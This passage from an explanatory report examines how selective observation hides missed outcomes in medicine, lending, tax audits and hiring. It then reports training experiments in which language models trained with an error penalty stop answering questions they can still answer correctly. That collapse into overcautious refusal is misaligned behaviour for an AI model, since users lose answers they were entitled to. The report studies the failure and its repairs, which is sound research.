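| Any number of signs, Korea | 1 of 298 | 55 of 298 (18%) | 4 (1%) | 41 (14%) |
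| Any number of signs, Italy | 0 of 166 | 43 of 166 (26%) | 2 (1%) | 37 (22%) |

The result is reassuring about patients with two or more signs. None of the 413 in the Korean and Italian groups, matched or unmatched, had a good outcome, which suggests a true rate of good outcomes below about 1%. Continued treatment did keep some of them alive with severe disability, which many families would not want.

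The results for the other patients are more worrying. The paper's abstract reports good outcomes in 18–26% of controls with at most one sign, but those percentages include controls with two or more signs, none of whom recovered well. Without them, the rate is about 37% in Korea (55 of 148) and 46% in Italy (43 of 94). After reweighting the controls to resemble the withdrawal group, Lagebrant and colleagues estimated that 85 to 88 of the 497 patients would have recovered well if treatment had continued.

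This estimate is probably too high. Two patients can match on every recorded fact while a doctor at the bedside sees a reason to give up on only one of them. The withdrawal group contains only patients whose doctors gave up, while the matched controls also include people whom those same doctors would have kept treating. The groups also differed because one came from clinical trials that mostly enrolled patients with heart problems and the other from registries covering all causes of cardiac arrest.

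A second comparison in the same paper avoids part of this problem. It matched patients from the whole of each group, including trial patients whose doctors never withdrew treatment. In both groups, 31–32% had good outcomes. If withdrawal had prevented 88 good recoveries among the trials' 2,768 eligible patients, the rates should have differed by about three percentage points. Differences in care between countries could hide a gap of that size, so this result doesn't show that withdrawal is harmless. But it makes the largest estimates of harm harder to believe, and it should be quoted alongside the 18–26% figure.

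### Mistakes that everyone makes

Lagebrant and colleagues could look for patients who died but might have recovered with continued treatment only because some hospitals kept treating patients whom others would have let die. If Korean and Italian doctors adopted the usual practice of stopping treatment, the next study would have no controls.

Even the reassuring result for patients with two or more signs depends on what doctors in those countries did. Elmer and colleagues note that pessimism may lead doctors to treat less intensively even where they don't withdraw life support. If doctors everywhere hold back a treatment that would have helped, patients do badly in every country and the comparison shows no difference. Expert panels have the same weakness. The 36% of cases that Elmer's specialists unanimously considered hopeless may well have been hopeless, but the specialists' agreement is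 limited evidence for this because they have all seen such patients die after life support was withdrawn.

The same would apply to chatbots. If one company's chatbot asks clarifying questions and another's doesn't, comparing user satisfaction could show that the second has lost a useful behaviour, provided that the users and their requests are similar. If every company trained its chatbot with similar raters and all the chatbots stopped asking, this comparison would be impossible.

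Statistical methods can help decide which missing outcomes are worth collecting. *Hidden Tails* (2026) derives the range of risks consistent with selectively observed data, and ranks missing outcomes by how much each would narrow that range relative to its cost. Collecting these outcomes still requires someone to approve a case that everyone currently refuses.

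## Deliberate exploration in lending, tax audits and hiring

A lender that wants to know whether it is refusing good borrowers can lend to some of the people it would normally refuse. If it picks them by lottery, it knows how likely each applicant was to get a loan. It can then use the results to estimate how many of the others it refused would have repaid.

### Counting one borrower as twenty

Suppose 10,000 people apply for a loan. The lender's model approves 6,000 of them, and 600 of these default. The lender also gives each of the 4,000 rejected applicants a separate 5% chance of a loan. About 200 receive one, and 80 of those default.

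If the lender simply counts the loans it made, it finds 680 defaults in 6,200 loans, or 11%. This is far too low as an estimate for all applicants, because the lottery reached only one rejected applicant in twenty. Inverse-probability weighting corrects for this by dividing each observed outcome by its chance of being observed:

estimated average = (1/N) × sum over observed cases of (outcome / chance of observing it),

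where N is the number of all cases, observed or not. The model's own approvals had a chance of 1, so their 600 defaults count once. Each default from the lottery counts 1/0.05 = 20 times, which gives 1,600. The estimate is therefore 2,200 defaults among 10,000 applicants, or 22%.

The same data can test a lending rule that nobody has used yet. This is *off-policy evaluation*, estimating how one policy would perform from data that another policy produced. Each outcome's weight is the chance that the new policy would take the recorded action, divided by the chance that the old policy took it. Suppose a new model would approve 1,000 of the rejected applicants in place of 1,000 people the lender now accepts. If 50 of the newly approved applicants had received lottery loans and 10 of them defaulted, the estimate for the whole group is 10/0.05 = 200 defaults. If 350 of the people they would replace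 defaulted, the new model would prevent about 150 defaults.

The lender has to know each applicant's true chance of getting a loan. Suppose loan officers quietly block 50 of the 200 lottery loans because the applicants look hopeless, and 40 of those applicants would have defaulted. The records now contain 40 defaults instead of 80, so the estimated number of defaults among rejected applicants falls from 1,600 to 800. Weighting can't correct for applicants who had no chance of a loan, just as it can't for defendants whom no judge releases. A greedy learner's records have this gap for every action it has stopped taking.

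A very small chance of a lottery loan is almost as bad as none. If 1,600 of the 4,000 rejected applicants would default, the estimate of that number is typically off by √(1,600 × (1 − p)/p), where p is each applicant's chance of a lottery loan. The typical error is about 174 at 5% and 564 at 0.5%. At 0.05%, the lender makes only about two lottery loans and the typical error is 1,788, more than the 1,600 being estimated. Analysts often cap the largest weights to reduce this noise, but this biases the estimate because rare cases then count for too little. Raising the smallest chances before the lottery avoids the bias but means making more loans to people with poor model scores.

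### Loans without a credit check

Few lenders grant loans by lottery. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses data from one that did, Monedo, which made small consumer loans in Spain. Monedo granted 1,967 loans without scoring the applicants, so that it could test its models on a representative sample of them. Of these borrowers, 66% fell behind on payments for at least three months in a row, compared with 39% for the 39,579 loans Monedo granted after scoring.

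These numbers also allow a rough estimate of how many good borrowers Monedo turned away. It historically accepted 20–40% of applicants. If the random loans and the ordinary loans came from the same population, 73–84% of the rejected applicants would have failed to repay. The other 16–27% would have repaid, but the ordinary loan records do not include them.

Kozodoi and colleagues trained a model on the ordinary loans and used the random ones to check different ways of predicting its performance. The usual way, testing the model on other accepted loans, gave an AUC that was off by about 0.12 from the true value of 0.80. Its estimate of the default rate among the 20–40% of applicants whom the model rated safest was off by 3.6 percentage points from the true rate of 24%. In a simulated market where the lender accepted only 15% of applicants, the usual test predicted a default rate of 1.4%, but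 the true rate was 21%.

Reweighting the accepted loans to resemble all applicants hardly helped. A much better method keeps rejected applicants in the test, randomly assigns each one an outcome using the old model's risk score, and averages the results over many repetitions. This cut the errors to 0.01 in AUC and 1.3 percentage points in the default rate. The method works when the old scores are roughly right, and in simulations it still beat the usual test after a lot of noise was added to them. But if the old model wrongly rates a whole group as almost certain to default, the assigned outcomes will contain the same error.

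Lenders also train new models on guessed outcomes for rejected applicants, which is called *reject inference*. Kozodoi and colleagues propose adding only a small share of these applicants to the training data. Their method skips those who differ most from accepted borrowers and uses only those whose outcome a simple model predicts with confidence. On the random loans, it lowered the default rate among the safest-rated applicants from 23.9% to 22.1%, whereas simply labelling every rejected applicant as a defaulter raised it to 31.4%.

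The researchers had to return to their simulation, where they knew everyone's outcome, to measure how much better real outcomes would have been than reject inference. In the simulation, reject inference recovered between 22% and 36% of the accuracy lost through missing outcomes, depending on the measure, and recovering the rest required real outcomes. This is unsurprising because the method leaves out the people the lender knows least about.

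Kozodoi and colleagues call a random sample "very costly to obtain" but don't report what Monedo's sample cost. Their profit calculations assume loans of $375 at 17.33% interest. On those terms, if 66% of borrowers default and the lender loses half of what each defaulter owes, the average loss is about $80 per loan, or $158,000 for all 1,967 loans. The loan terms come from US statistics, so this is only a rough guide to Monedo's actual cost.

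### Audits by lottery

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has run a much larger lottery for years. Most of its audits target returns that look suspicious, but its National Research Program also audits a random sample of about 15,000 returns a year, checking each one almost line by line. The IRS samples some groups of taxpayers at higher rates than others and weights the results accordingly. It uses the results to train a model that helps choose other audits, and to estimate part of the *tax gap*, the difference between the tax people owe and the tax they pay on time. The gap was $496 billion a year in 2014–2016, according to *Tax Gap* (2024), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO.

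Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, asked whether one set of audits could both recover a lot of tax and give an unbiased estimate of how much people underreport. They call this an *optimize-and-estimate* problem. Their method, adaptive bin sampling, repeats these steps each year:

1. A model predicts how much extra tax an audit of each return would find.
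2. The program groups returns with similar predictions into bins.
3. It gives each bin a chance of selection that rises with the predicted amount. One setting controls how steeply the chance rises, from nearly random to nearly greedy, and another can guarantee every bin a minimum chance.
4. It repeatedly draws a bin according to these chances, then picks a return at random within the bin.
5. After the audits, it estimates average underreporting by inverse-probability weighting and retrains the model on the results.

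If an audit finds $500 on a return that had a 2% chance of selection, that return adds $25,000 to the estimated total. The program can therefore concentrate on suspicious returns and still learn about the rest.

Henderson and colleagues tested this on research audits from 2006 to 2014, treating the sampled returns as the whole population. Each method could choose 600 audits a year from more than 10,000 returns and saw the results a year later. The table shows averages over 20 repetitions. *Bias* is how far the estimate of underreporting was off on average, and *spread* is how much it varied between repetitions.

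| Method | Tax recovered | Bias | Spread | Audits that found less than $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | $12.7m | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |
| Greedy | $43.6m | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Epsilon-greedy, model's estimate | $41.3m | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Epsilon-greedy, estimate from its random audits only | $41.3m | 4.3% | 37.4% | 38.3% |
| Adaptive bins, highest revenue | $41.5m | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
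| Adaptive bins, less spread | $40.5m | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |

Greedy selection recovered the most tax, though its lead over every method except random selection was within the margin of error. Tax returns vary so much that a greedy learner still samples many kinds, and every method started with two years of random audits. Greedy selection was weak at estimating underreporting, and a 16% error in the estimate of the national tax gap would amount to tens of billions of dollars.

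Adaptive bins give unbiased estimates, but with 600 audits those estimates were usually far off in any one year, which weakens the case for using them. Taking bias and spread together, the typical error was about 25% for the steadier version of adaptive bins and 10% for epsilon-greedy with the model's estimate. Henderson and colleagues still prefer adaptive bins because public agencies often need estimates that are provably unbiased, and no such proof exists for the model's estimate.

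In tests, an upper-confidence-bound method, which favours returns with uncertain predictions, audited high earners more often than the greedy method did but recovered no more tax. Predictions for high earners were less accurate, and some of that uncertainty may have been noise that further audits would not remove. Such noise is hard to distinguish from a real gap in knowledge, so an exploration bonus may reward both.

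Critics object that random audits burden honest people. More than half of the random audits in the test found almost nothing, compared with 37% of the greedy ones, and such audits can make people less compliant later. Random audits also take auditors away from returns that would bring in more money. Henderson and colleagues report that the research sample had been shrinking and was under pressure to shrink further. Auditors have since become scarcer, and IRS audits collected $3.5 billion less in the 2025 fiscal year as the agency lost thousands of staff, according to CBS News' *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds*.

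Random selection doesn't guarantee good data either. Examiners miss some underreporting even in research audits, and GAO reports that the IRS applies a large statistical correction for this. The IRS has also piloted an AI method for choosing the sample, but GAO found that the agency hadn't documented key parts of it. Analysts can't weight the results correctly unless they can reconstruct each return's chance of selection.

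### Why Black taxpayers faced more audits

The random audits later helped explain a racial disparity in audit rates. The IRS doesn't record race, so Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, estimated it from taxpayers' names and neighbourhoods. Using about 148 million returns and 780,000 audits, they found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. Most of the disparity arose among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a benefit for low earners paid through the tax system.

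Measuring this ratio didn't require random audits, because the IRS knows whom it audited. But ordinary audit records couldn't show whether Black claimants underreported more tax, since those records cover only the returns that the IRS already suspected. For this, Elzayn and colleagues used nearly 72,000 random audits. They wrote the audit rate for people of a given race who underreport a given amount as

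(share of audited people with that amount) × (overall audit rate) / (share of all people with that amount),

with every term referring to people of that race. The ordinary records supply the first two terms, and only random audits can supply the third. The calculation showed that Black claimants faced higher audit rates than other claimants at every level of underreporting, including none.

The researchers then used the random audits to simulate other ways of selecting EITC claimants, keeping the total number of audits the same.

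| Basis for choosing audits | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, other claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS practice | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| True total underreporting | 0.74% | 1.63% |
| Predicted total underreporting | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| True overclaimed credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Predicted overclaimed credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |

If the IRS had looked for the largest amounts of unreported tax, it would have audited Black claimants less often than others. It audits them more often when it looks only for wrongly claimed *refundable credits*, which the government pays even to people who owe no tax. Most of the largest underreporters hid business income, and they were disproportionately not Black. Black claimants' returns more often broke the rules on which children a taxpayer may claim, and those mistakes affect credits.

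The IRS keeps its selection rules confidential, so these simulations only approximate them. The simulations are consistent with what the agency has published about its main program for EITC audits, which targets overclaimed credits and accounts for 78.5% of the disparity among claimants. According to GAO, the program's main performance measure is the share of audits that change nothing. A program can do well on this measure by repeatedly finding the errors it looks for, while people who hide business income go unaudited. Random audits of whole returns brought those people into the data.

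Elzayn and colleagues found that targeting total underreporting would detect more unpaid tax. Each audit would cost more, though, because checking business income takes more work than asking for proof that a child lives at home.

### An exploration bonus for job applicants

In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2020) studied 88,666 applications for jobs in areas such as consulting and data science at a large US company. Recruiters there rejected 95% of applicants based on their résumés, and only about 10% of interviews led to a hire.

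The researchers compared the recruiters with two models. Both started from data on people interviewed in 2016 and 2017, then chose whom to interview from the applicants of 2018 and early 2019. The *updated model* was a greedy learner that picked the applicants with the highest predicted chance of being hired and retrained on new results after every 100 applications. The *exploration model* did the same but added a bonus for applicants whose records were unusual in its training data. Li and colleagues note that many firms train a model once and never update it, but their main comparison doesn't include such a model.

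| | Recruiters | Updated model | Exploration model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews leading to a hire | 10% | 32% | 27% |
| Black and Hispanic share of those selected | 9.4% | 4.2% | 24.3% |
| Women's share of those selected | 34% | 41% | 38% |

Black and Hispanic people made up about 13% of applicants in this period. The updated model chose far fewer of them than the recruiters did, and the exploration model chose far more, although it had no diversity target. When the researchers removed race, ethnicity and gender from the exploration model's inputs, the Black and Hispanic share of the applicants it chose fell from 24% to 14%, still above the recruiters' figure.

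The models often chose people whom the recruiters had never interviewed, so Li and colleagues estimated the models' hiring rates in three ways.

The first comparison included only applicants who were interviewed. Those with high scores from either model were more likely to be hired, while the recruiters' apparent preferences barely predicted who was hired. But recruiters might still have been good at screening out the worst applicants, who would then be missing from this comparison.

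The figures in the table come from inverse-probability weighting. The researchers had to estimate each applicant's chance of an interview, which would be known in a real lottery, and the method fails if recruiters acted on information missing from the data. Li and colleagues think this unlikely because recruiters saw little more than the researchers did and never met the applicants. They also found that none of the applicants selected by the models had an estimated chance of an interview close to zero.

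Finally, they used the company's random assignment of applicants to recruiters. As with bail judges, some recruiters were more lenient than others, so some applicants got an interview only because they were assigned a lenient recruiter. Among these borderline applicants, those with high scores from either model were more likely to be hired. Strict recruiters didn't pick better people than lenient ones, which suggests that recruiters had no useful hidden information. But this method covers only borderline cases, so it can't confirm the 27% or the 32%.

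These results are good evidence that both models would have chosen better than the recruiters, but weak evidence that exploration helped the company learn. The exploration model could learn only from those of its picks whom recruiters had also interviewed. If it selected 50 theatre graduates and recruiters had interviewed five of them, it received five results. Li and colleagues saw no sign that either model learned during the test period, and the exploration model had the lower overall hiring rate.

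They therefore ran simulations in which applicants from one group gradually improved until the company would have hired all of them. When that group was Black applicants, the exploration model responded to the change much sooner than the updated model, which eventually caught up because it still selected a few Black applicants. The updated model's delay was longest for the groups it had selected least, as expected of a greedy learner. When a group's quality fell instead, the exploration model soon selected fewer of its members.

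Exploration can't correct a biased measure of success. Both models predicted whether the company would hire someone, so if interviewers underrate a group, interviewing more of its members only produces more unfair rejections. The researchers had job performance ratings for too few people to test this properly.

### The price and who pays it

Lending at random cost Monedo money, since about two in three of the borrowers it selected this way fell behind on their payments. The borrowers had applied for the loans, but those who couldn't repay may have ended up worse off than if Monedo had refused them.

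In hiring, the exploration model produced about five fewer hires per 100 interviews than the updated model, so the company's staff spend more time interviewing for each hire. Some applicants with better predictions also lose interviews to people the model selects in order to explore. Those people get a chance they wouldn't otherwise have had, and a failed interview does them little harm.

Taxpayers, by contrast, don't ask to be audited and can't refuse. Elzayn and colleagues point out that low earners usually can't get their refunds while an audit is open, and that audits can discourage people from claiming benefits they are entitled to. But random selection doesn't single people out for resembling past offenders. Random audits are easier to justify if the government uses the results to make other audits fairer, as it could with the findings on race.

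A lottery is hardest to defend when the harm is serious and irreversible, or falls on people who never agreed to the risk. A court can't jail a random 5% of the defendants it considers safe, and releasing a random 5% of those it considers dangerous would put other people at risk. In such cases researchers have to compare judges or hospitals that already decide differently.

Organisations can reduce the risk of exploration by limiting it to borderline cases or small stakes. A lender might randomly approve only applicants who just missed the threshold, or offer randomly approved applicants smaller loans. With the first approach, applicants far below the threshold still have no chance of a loan, so the lender won't find out if the model is badly wrong about them. With the second, small loans may not show how people would handle large ones.

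A lottery would do little harm in the case of the chatbot that never asks clarifying questions. Suppose its developers make it ask in a random 5% of conversations. If asking satisfies 40% of users and answering without asking satisfies 60%, this disappoints about one extra user in every hundred conversations. But if a chatbot had learned to refuse requests for dangerous medical advice, its developers couldn't responsibly make it answer a random 5% of them to find out whether some refusals were mistaken.

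## A training experiment: language models that stop answering questions they can answer

A language model may decline a question because it cannot answer correctly, or because training has made answering so unlikely that nobody sees it happen, even though the model could answer correctly. Che and colleagues distinguished these cases by measuring how likely a model was to answer and, in a separate test, how often it was right when forced to answer.

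### A penalty for wrong answers

Many tests and training rewards give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. A guess then never scores worse than "I don't know", which encourages models to guess and so to state falsehoods confidently, a fault known as *hallucination*. Kalai and colleagues made this argument in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) and proposed penalising errors. In the version Che and colleagues studied, a correct answer scores +1, a wrong answer −λ, and abstaining 0.

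If the model is right with probability q, answering scores on average

q − λ(1 − q),

which is above zero only when q is greater than λ/(1 + λ). With λ = 1 the threshold is 50%. With λ = 4.5, the value in the main experiment, it is about 82%. A model that knew its own chances would answer a question it gets right 95% of the time, for an average of 0.725 points. It would decline one it gets right 60% of the time, because answering would lose 1.2 points on average.

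### Reading the probability directly

Che and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model with 1.5 billion parameters, on short factual questions. Four fifths of the questions were hard for the model, which initially answered them correctly only 15–35% of the time. The rest were easy, and it answered them correctly at least 90% of the time. The best policy is therefore to answer the easy questions and decline the hard ones.

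The model began every reply with one of two symbols, one for answering and one for refusing, and a refusal ended the reply. The researchers could therefore read the exact probability of an answer from the model's next-token probabilities, without sampling any answers, even if it was one in a million.

To test whether the knowledge was still there, the researchers fixed the first symbol to "answer" and graded what followed. They did this 256 times for each of 500 easy questions held out of training. Ordinary sampling would rarely have produced an answer to grade. If the chance of an answer is one in two million, 256 samples have about a 1 in 8,000 chance of containing one.

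### Ten steps to silence

Before training, the model's median probability of answering across the 500 questions was 1.000. After ten training steps it was below 0.008 in all three runs, which differed only in their random seeds, and by step 8,000 it was at most 0.00002. When it had to answer, the model was right 94–97% of the time throughout training. For 432 to 461 of the 500 questions, depending on the run, the researchers could show with 95% confidence that accuracy stayed at every check above 82%, the threshold above which the scoring rule rewards answering.

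A second set of runs used the same random numbers but removed the reward signal from the hard questions, leaving their KL penalty in place. The median probability of answering the easy questions then stayed at 1.000. So the losses on the hard questions had made the models stop answering the easy ones, presumably through the parameters that all questions share. The comparison doesn't show which parts of the network caused the effect.

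The runs are also consistent with the proof that the KL penalty's gradient shrinks along with the reward's. At the end of training, the reward gradient on a fixed batch of questions was zero and the KL gradient was below 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, while the reward gradient in the comparison run was 108.

The KL penalty for always refusing is also small. For a model that initially answers 99.9% of the time, the penalty is β × ln(1,000), or 6.9β. That is 0.35 points even at β = 0.05, the top of the usual range.

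### Why the reward curve looks healthy

Suppose the model is right on 25% of attempts at hard questions and 95% of attempts at easy ones. The average scores on the training mixture are then:

| Policy | Average score per question |
|---|---|
| Answer everything | −2.36 |
| Refuse everything | 0 |
| Answer only the easy questions | +0.15 |

Refusing everything achieves about 94% of the possible improvement. A developer watching the average reward would see a large gain and then a plateau, and could easily mistake the missing 0.15 points for the limit of a small model's ability. In the experiment, average reward rose over the first stretch of training in two of the three runs. The third run collapsed before that stretch ended.

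The share of questions the model answers would reveal the change, but the penalty is also meant to lower that share. To distinguish the intended caution from a collapse in answering, developers need questions they know the model can answer and a way to make it try. They also have to suspect that answering is the behaviour the model has lost. Developers could run a similar test for clarifying questions by starting the model's reply with the opening words of a question and having raters judge the result.

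### A recovery after 6,000 steps

Che and colleagues also trained a version with seven billion parameters, in a single run. Given the option to refuse, it initially answered only about half the questions it could answer. Its median probability of answering the easy questions also collapsed within ten steps, then stayed near one in 10,000 for roughly 6,000 steps. The median recovered at some point between steps 6,310 and 7,943 and finished at 1.0. The recovery was incomplete. The mean probability was 0.65, so the half of the questions with the lowest probabilities averaged at most about 0.3.

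Ordinary feedback eventually brought the behaviour back in this run, because the model still answered occasionally and the checker scored those answers correctly. The mistake was therefore not strictly "uncorrectable". But anyone who had stopped training at step 6,000 would have had a model that almost never answered these questions. If it answered each one with a probability of one in 10,000, a tester who asked 1,000 of them would have had only about a 10% chance of seeing even one answer. Whether ordinary feedback can correct a mistake therefore depends on how many samples the developers are prepared to collect.

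They can't easily work out that number in advance. In simulations of a simplified model with a weak sense of its own accuracy, raising λ from 3.5 to 4 increased the recovery time from at most 10 units of training time to more than 10 million. The smaller language model did not recover in 8,000 steps.

### The penalty that group normalisation removes

A developer who sets λ at 4.5 may end up training with an effective penalty of 1, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. Take a group of eight samples with seven refusals and one wrong answer. With λ = 4.5, the average is −0.56 and the standard deviation 1.49, so the wrong answer's advantage is

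(−4.5 + 0.56) / 1.49 ≈ −2.65.

With λ = 1, the average is −0.125, the standard deviation is 0.33, and the advantage is again −2.65, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the penalty and leaves only its sign. A lone correct answer gets +2.65.

When answers are so rare that a group seldom contains two, GRPO therefore makes answering more likely on any question the model gets right more than half the time. For a question it gets right 60% of the time, the average advantage of a lone answer is +0.53, although the scoring rule gives answering an average score of −1.2. Once several samples in a group are answers, the intended penalty takes effect again and makes answering less likely. If each question had its own parameter, the answer rate on such questions would settle at a level set by the group size, not by λ.

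Che and colleagues checked this by training only four parameters on top of a frozen Qwen model. When answers were rare, penalties of 1, 4 and 9 produced the same push. When the groups were enlarged from 64 to 256, the point where the penalty stopped mattering moved by a factor of 3.8, close to the predicted 4. The full training runs didn't divide by the standard deviation, so they don't test this effect, and it can't have caused their collapse.

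### Always answer, then decide what to show

The proposed repair removes refusal from training. The model answers every question and reports a confidence c between 0 and 1, and the developers apply the 82% threshold only when people use the model. The reward for each answer is

2 × (1 if correct, otherwise 0) + 1 − (outcome − c)²,

where the outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term, known as the Brier score, makes honesty the best policy. If the model is right 25% of the time, reporting 0.25 costs 0.19 on average, while reporting 0.9 costs 0.61.

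Without the first term, a model could increase its reward by becoming less accurate. Under the confidence terms alone, a model that is right 25% of the time and reports 25% confidence averages 0.81, while a model that is always wrong and reports zero confidence gets the maximum of 1. Adding the first term, a doubled reward for correctness, raises the first model's average to 1.31 and leaves the second's at 1.

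Every sample now contains an answer, so the checker always has answers to score. In the three small-model runs, the share of questions whose answers passed the threshold rose from 47% to 78–81%, accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and the average squared error of the confidence report fell from 0.27 to 0.22. In the single larger run, these measures ended at 98%, 94% and 0.05.

These figures show that the model kept answering, but they are weaker evidence that it learned to recognise its own mistakes. If accuracy and squared error cover the same questions, always giving the average accuracy as the confidence would do about as well, with a squared error of 0.22 at 69% accuracy and 0.055 at 94%. The confidence also came from a small readout trained on the model's internal state, and Che and colleagues didn't test whether a model could learn to state its confidence in words.

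The simulations are clearer on this point because the best possible policy is known. With a strong confidence signal, that policy answers 47% of questions. The repaired method answered 44% and earned 97% of the best possible score, while the method that included refusals in training answered none.

### Refusals in the model's own words

Che and colleagues used only one model family and built the training mixture so that answering everything would lose points, a necessary condition for collapse in their theory. The grading was imperfect, but a manual check of 3,600 answers found that most errors were correct answers marked wrong, and correcting them didn't change the conclusions. No replication or published reply seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

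Their models also refused with a single designated symbol, whereas a chatbot can refuse in many different words. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) had already reported a similar collapse in a model that refused with ordinary phrases such as "I don't know". They trained Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, on factual questions. Before training, it got 39% right and 55% wrong and abstained on the rest. With λ = 1, answering everything would therefore have lost points here too. When trained on batches of 64 questions, the model soon abstained every time and stopped learning. Larger batches avoided total collapse, though accuracy still fell early in training.

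Gao and colleagues attribute this to the groups of samples early in training. Most of the groups that affected abstaining contained wrong answers and abstentions but no correct answers, so abstaining always scored higher in those groups. They didn't force the model to answer after it had stopped, so we can't tell from their result whether it could still answer correctly.

The experiment also produced the opposite failure. In one variant, the first stage of training rewarded only correct answers, and the model stopped abstaining. The second stage rewarded abstaining whenever none of the eight samples was correct, but the model no longer produced any abstentions to reward. Another variant used the second stage's reward on half the data from the start.

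| Llama-3.1-8B after both stages | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage rewarded only correct answers | 55.5% | 0.0% | 44.5% |
| First stage also rewarded abstaining, on half the data | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% |

The second stage was the same in both variants, but it could increase abstaining only in the model that still sometimes abstained. This fits the expectation that corrected feedback should not restore an extinguished behaviour. The untrained model had abstained on 6% of questions, so the behaviour was present before training.

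### Two methods that did not collapse

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, used the same rule with λ = 1 to train Llama-3.1-8B, giving it web pages to consult for each question. Wrong answers fell from 43.5% to 19.4%, correct ones rose from 48.8% to 56.6%, and the model abstained on the remaining 24%. On a set of questions that almost no method could answer, it abstained 84.5% of the time.

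Che and colleagues see no contradiction. With λ = 1, group normalisation leaves the threshold at 50%, where the designers put it. The web pages also made the questions easier, so answering everything may not have lost points. This explanation fits less well with the results without web pages, where a Qwen model began with 31% right and 48% wrong but still answered about a third of the questions after training. Unless that training used web pages, the condition for collapse probably held, yet the model didn't stop answering. The condition, which is necessary for collapse in the theory, may therefore not be enough to cause it in practice.

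Wei and colleagues did see a collapse when they replaced the language model that graded answers with a simple rule-based checker. The trained model answered 3.6% of questions wrongly and almost none correctly, and abstained on the rest. They attribute this to the checker's poorer feedback. One plausible explanation is that a rigid checker rejects correct answers in unexpected wording, which makes answering look less worthwhile than it is.

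*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the reward for abstaining to suit each question. It adds 1 − 2p̂ to the advantage of every abstention, where p̂ is the share of attempted answers in a group that are correct. If one attempt in four is correct, the advantage of abstaining rises by 0.5, and if all are correct, it falls by 1. The method's abstentions were better than those of Wei and colleagues' method on 17 of 31 test sets, and its average accuracy was nearly the same. The difference is small, and it comes from a single run of 20 steps on 656 questions.

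The adjustment could help prevent a collapse by penalising abstentions on questions that the model still sometimes answers correctly. It can't reverse a complete collapse, because when all eight samples abstain, there are no attempts from which to calculate p̂ and the method makes no adjustment.

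## Training experiments: rare correct solutions that disappear

A model can answer every question it receives and still lose some of its correct solutions, because it stops trying the methods that led to them. Researchers have studied this mostly by training models on mathematics with RLVR.

Raters may dislike a good clarifying question, but a checker that has the right answer accepts every correct solution, however unusual the method. So if correct solutions disappear in this setting, low scores aren't the cause. The solutions were sampled too rarely to be rewarded often, and updates from other samples made them even rarer.

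### One attempt or 256

*Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers to a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

A problem that the model solves on 1% of attempts has a pass@1 of 1% and a pass@256 of about 92%. If training lowers the success rate to 0.01%, pass@256 drops to 2.5%, but pass@1 drops by less than one percentage point. A benchmark's pass@k is the average over its problems, so a modest gain elsewhere is enough to hide this loss at k = 1. Here is a benchmark with only two problems:

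| | Success rate, problem A | Success rate, problem B | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 1% | 15.5% | 96% |
| After training | 80% | 0.01% | 40% | 51% |

Training more than doubles pass@1, yet the original model does better whenever both get eight attempts or more.

This pattern is called a pass@k *inversion* or crossover. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made it widely known with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, which compared RLVR models with the base models they started from. The trained models did better on the first attempt, but the base models overtook them when both had many. Six RLVR algorithms gave similar results. The base models could already produce the trained models' solutions, so Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR makes existing abilities more reliable without adding new ones. *Distillation*,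 which trains a model on another model's solutions, did add new abilities.

### The problems most at risk

Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, sorted problems by how often the base model solves them to predict which ones a model would stop solving.

| Group | Base model's success rate per attempt | Predicted effect of RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | above 60% | more reliable |
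| Reachable | 10–60% | more reliable |
| Boundary | about 0.2–10% | correct solutions may disappear |
| Out of reach | below about 0.2% | little to lose |

A model that solves a boundary problem 1% of the time will usually solve it within 256 attempts. But most training groups of eight answers won't contain a correct one, so they give no reward gradient. Meanwhile, updates from other problems make the model favour its usual methods more. If the rare method disappears before enough correct samples reinforce it, the model stops solving the problem. Zhou attributes this loss to the small samples, because training on the exact average reward would make correct solutions more likely however rare they were.

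To test the prediction, Zhou trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, on olympiad-level mathematics. He used GRPO with groups of eight and repeated the training with three random seeds. The last column of the table comes from a separate test on 3,000 problems.

| | pass@1 | pass@256 | Change in pass@256, boundary problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2% | 69.1% | |
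| GRPO | 25.1% | 68.3% | −39 points |
| GRPO with anchoring | 29.0% | 73.0% | +2 points |

Overall pass@256 fell by only 0.8 points under GRPO, about as much as it varied between runs. The evidence for a real loss comes from the boundary problems, where pass@256 fell by 36 to 42 points in all three runs. However, Zhou reports that GRPO lost an average of 654 boundary problems but only 201 problems across all groups, which is impossible because the total includes the boundary problems. The size of the loss therefore remains uncertain.

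The test problems weren't in the training set, so the model never sampled answers to them during training. The losses must have spread from the training problems through shared parameters, as in Che and colleagues' experiment.

The anchoring in the last row of the table is Zhou's proposed protection, *per-problem base anchoring*. For each training problem, a frozen copy of the base model writes eight answers. If at least one is correct, GRPO trains on the problem as usual. If none is, training ignores the reward and applies only a KL penalty that keeps the model close to the base model on that problem. This protected about 70% of the training problems. The test is crude because eight failures don't show whether the base model solves a problem 1% of the time or never.

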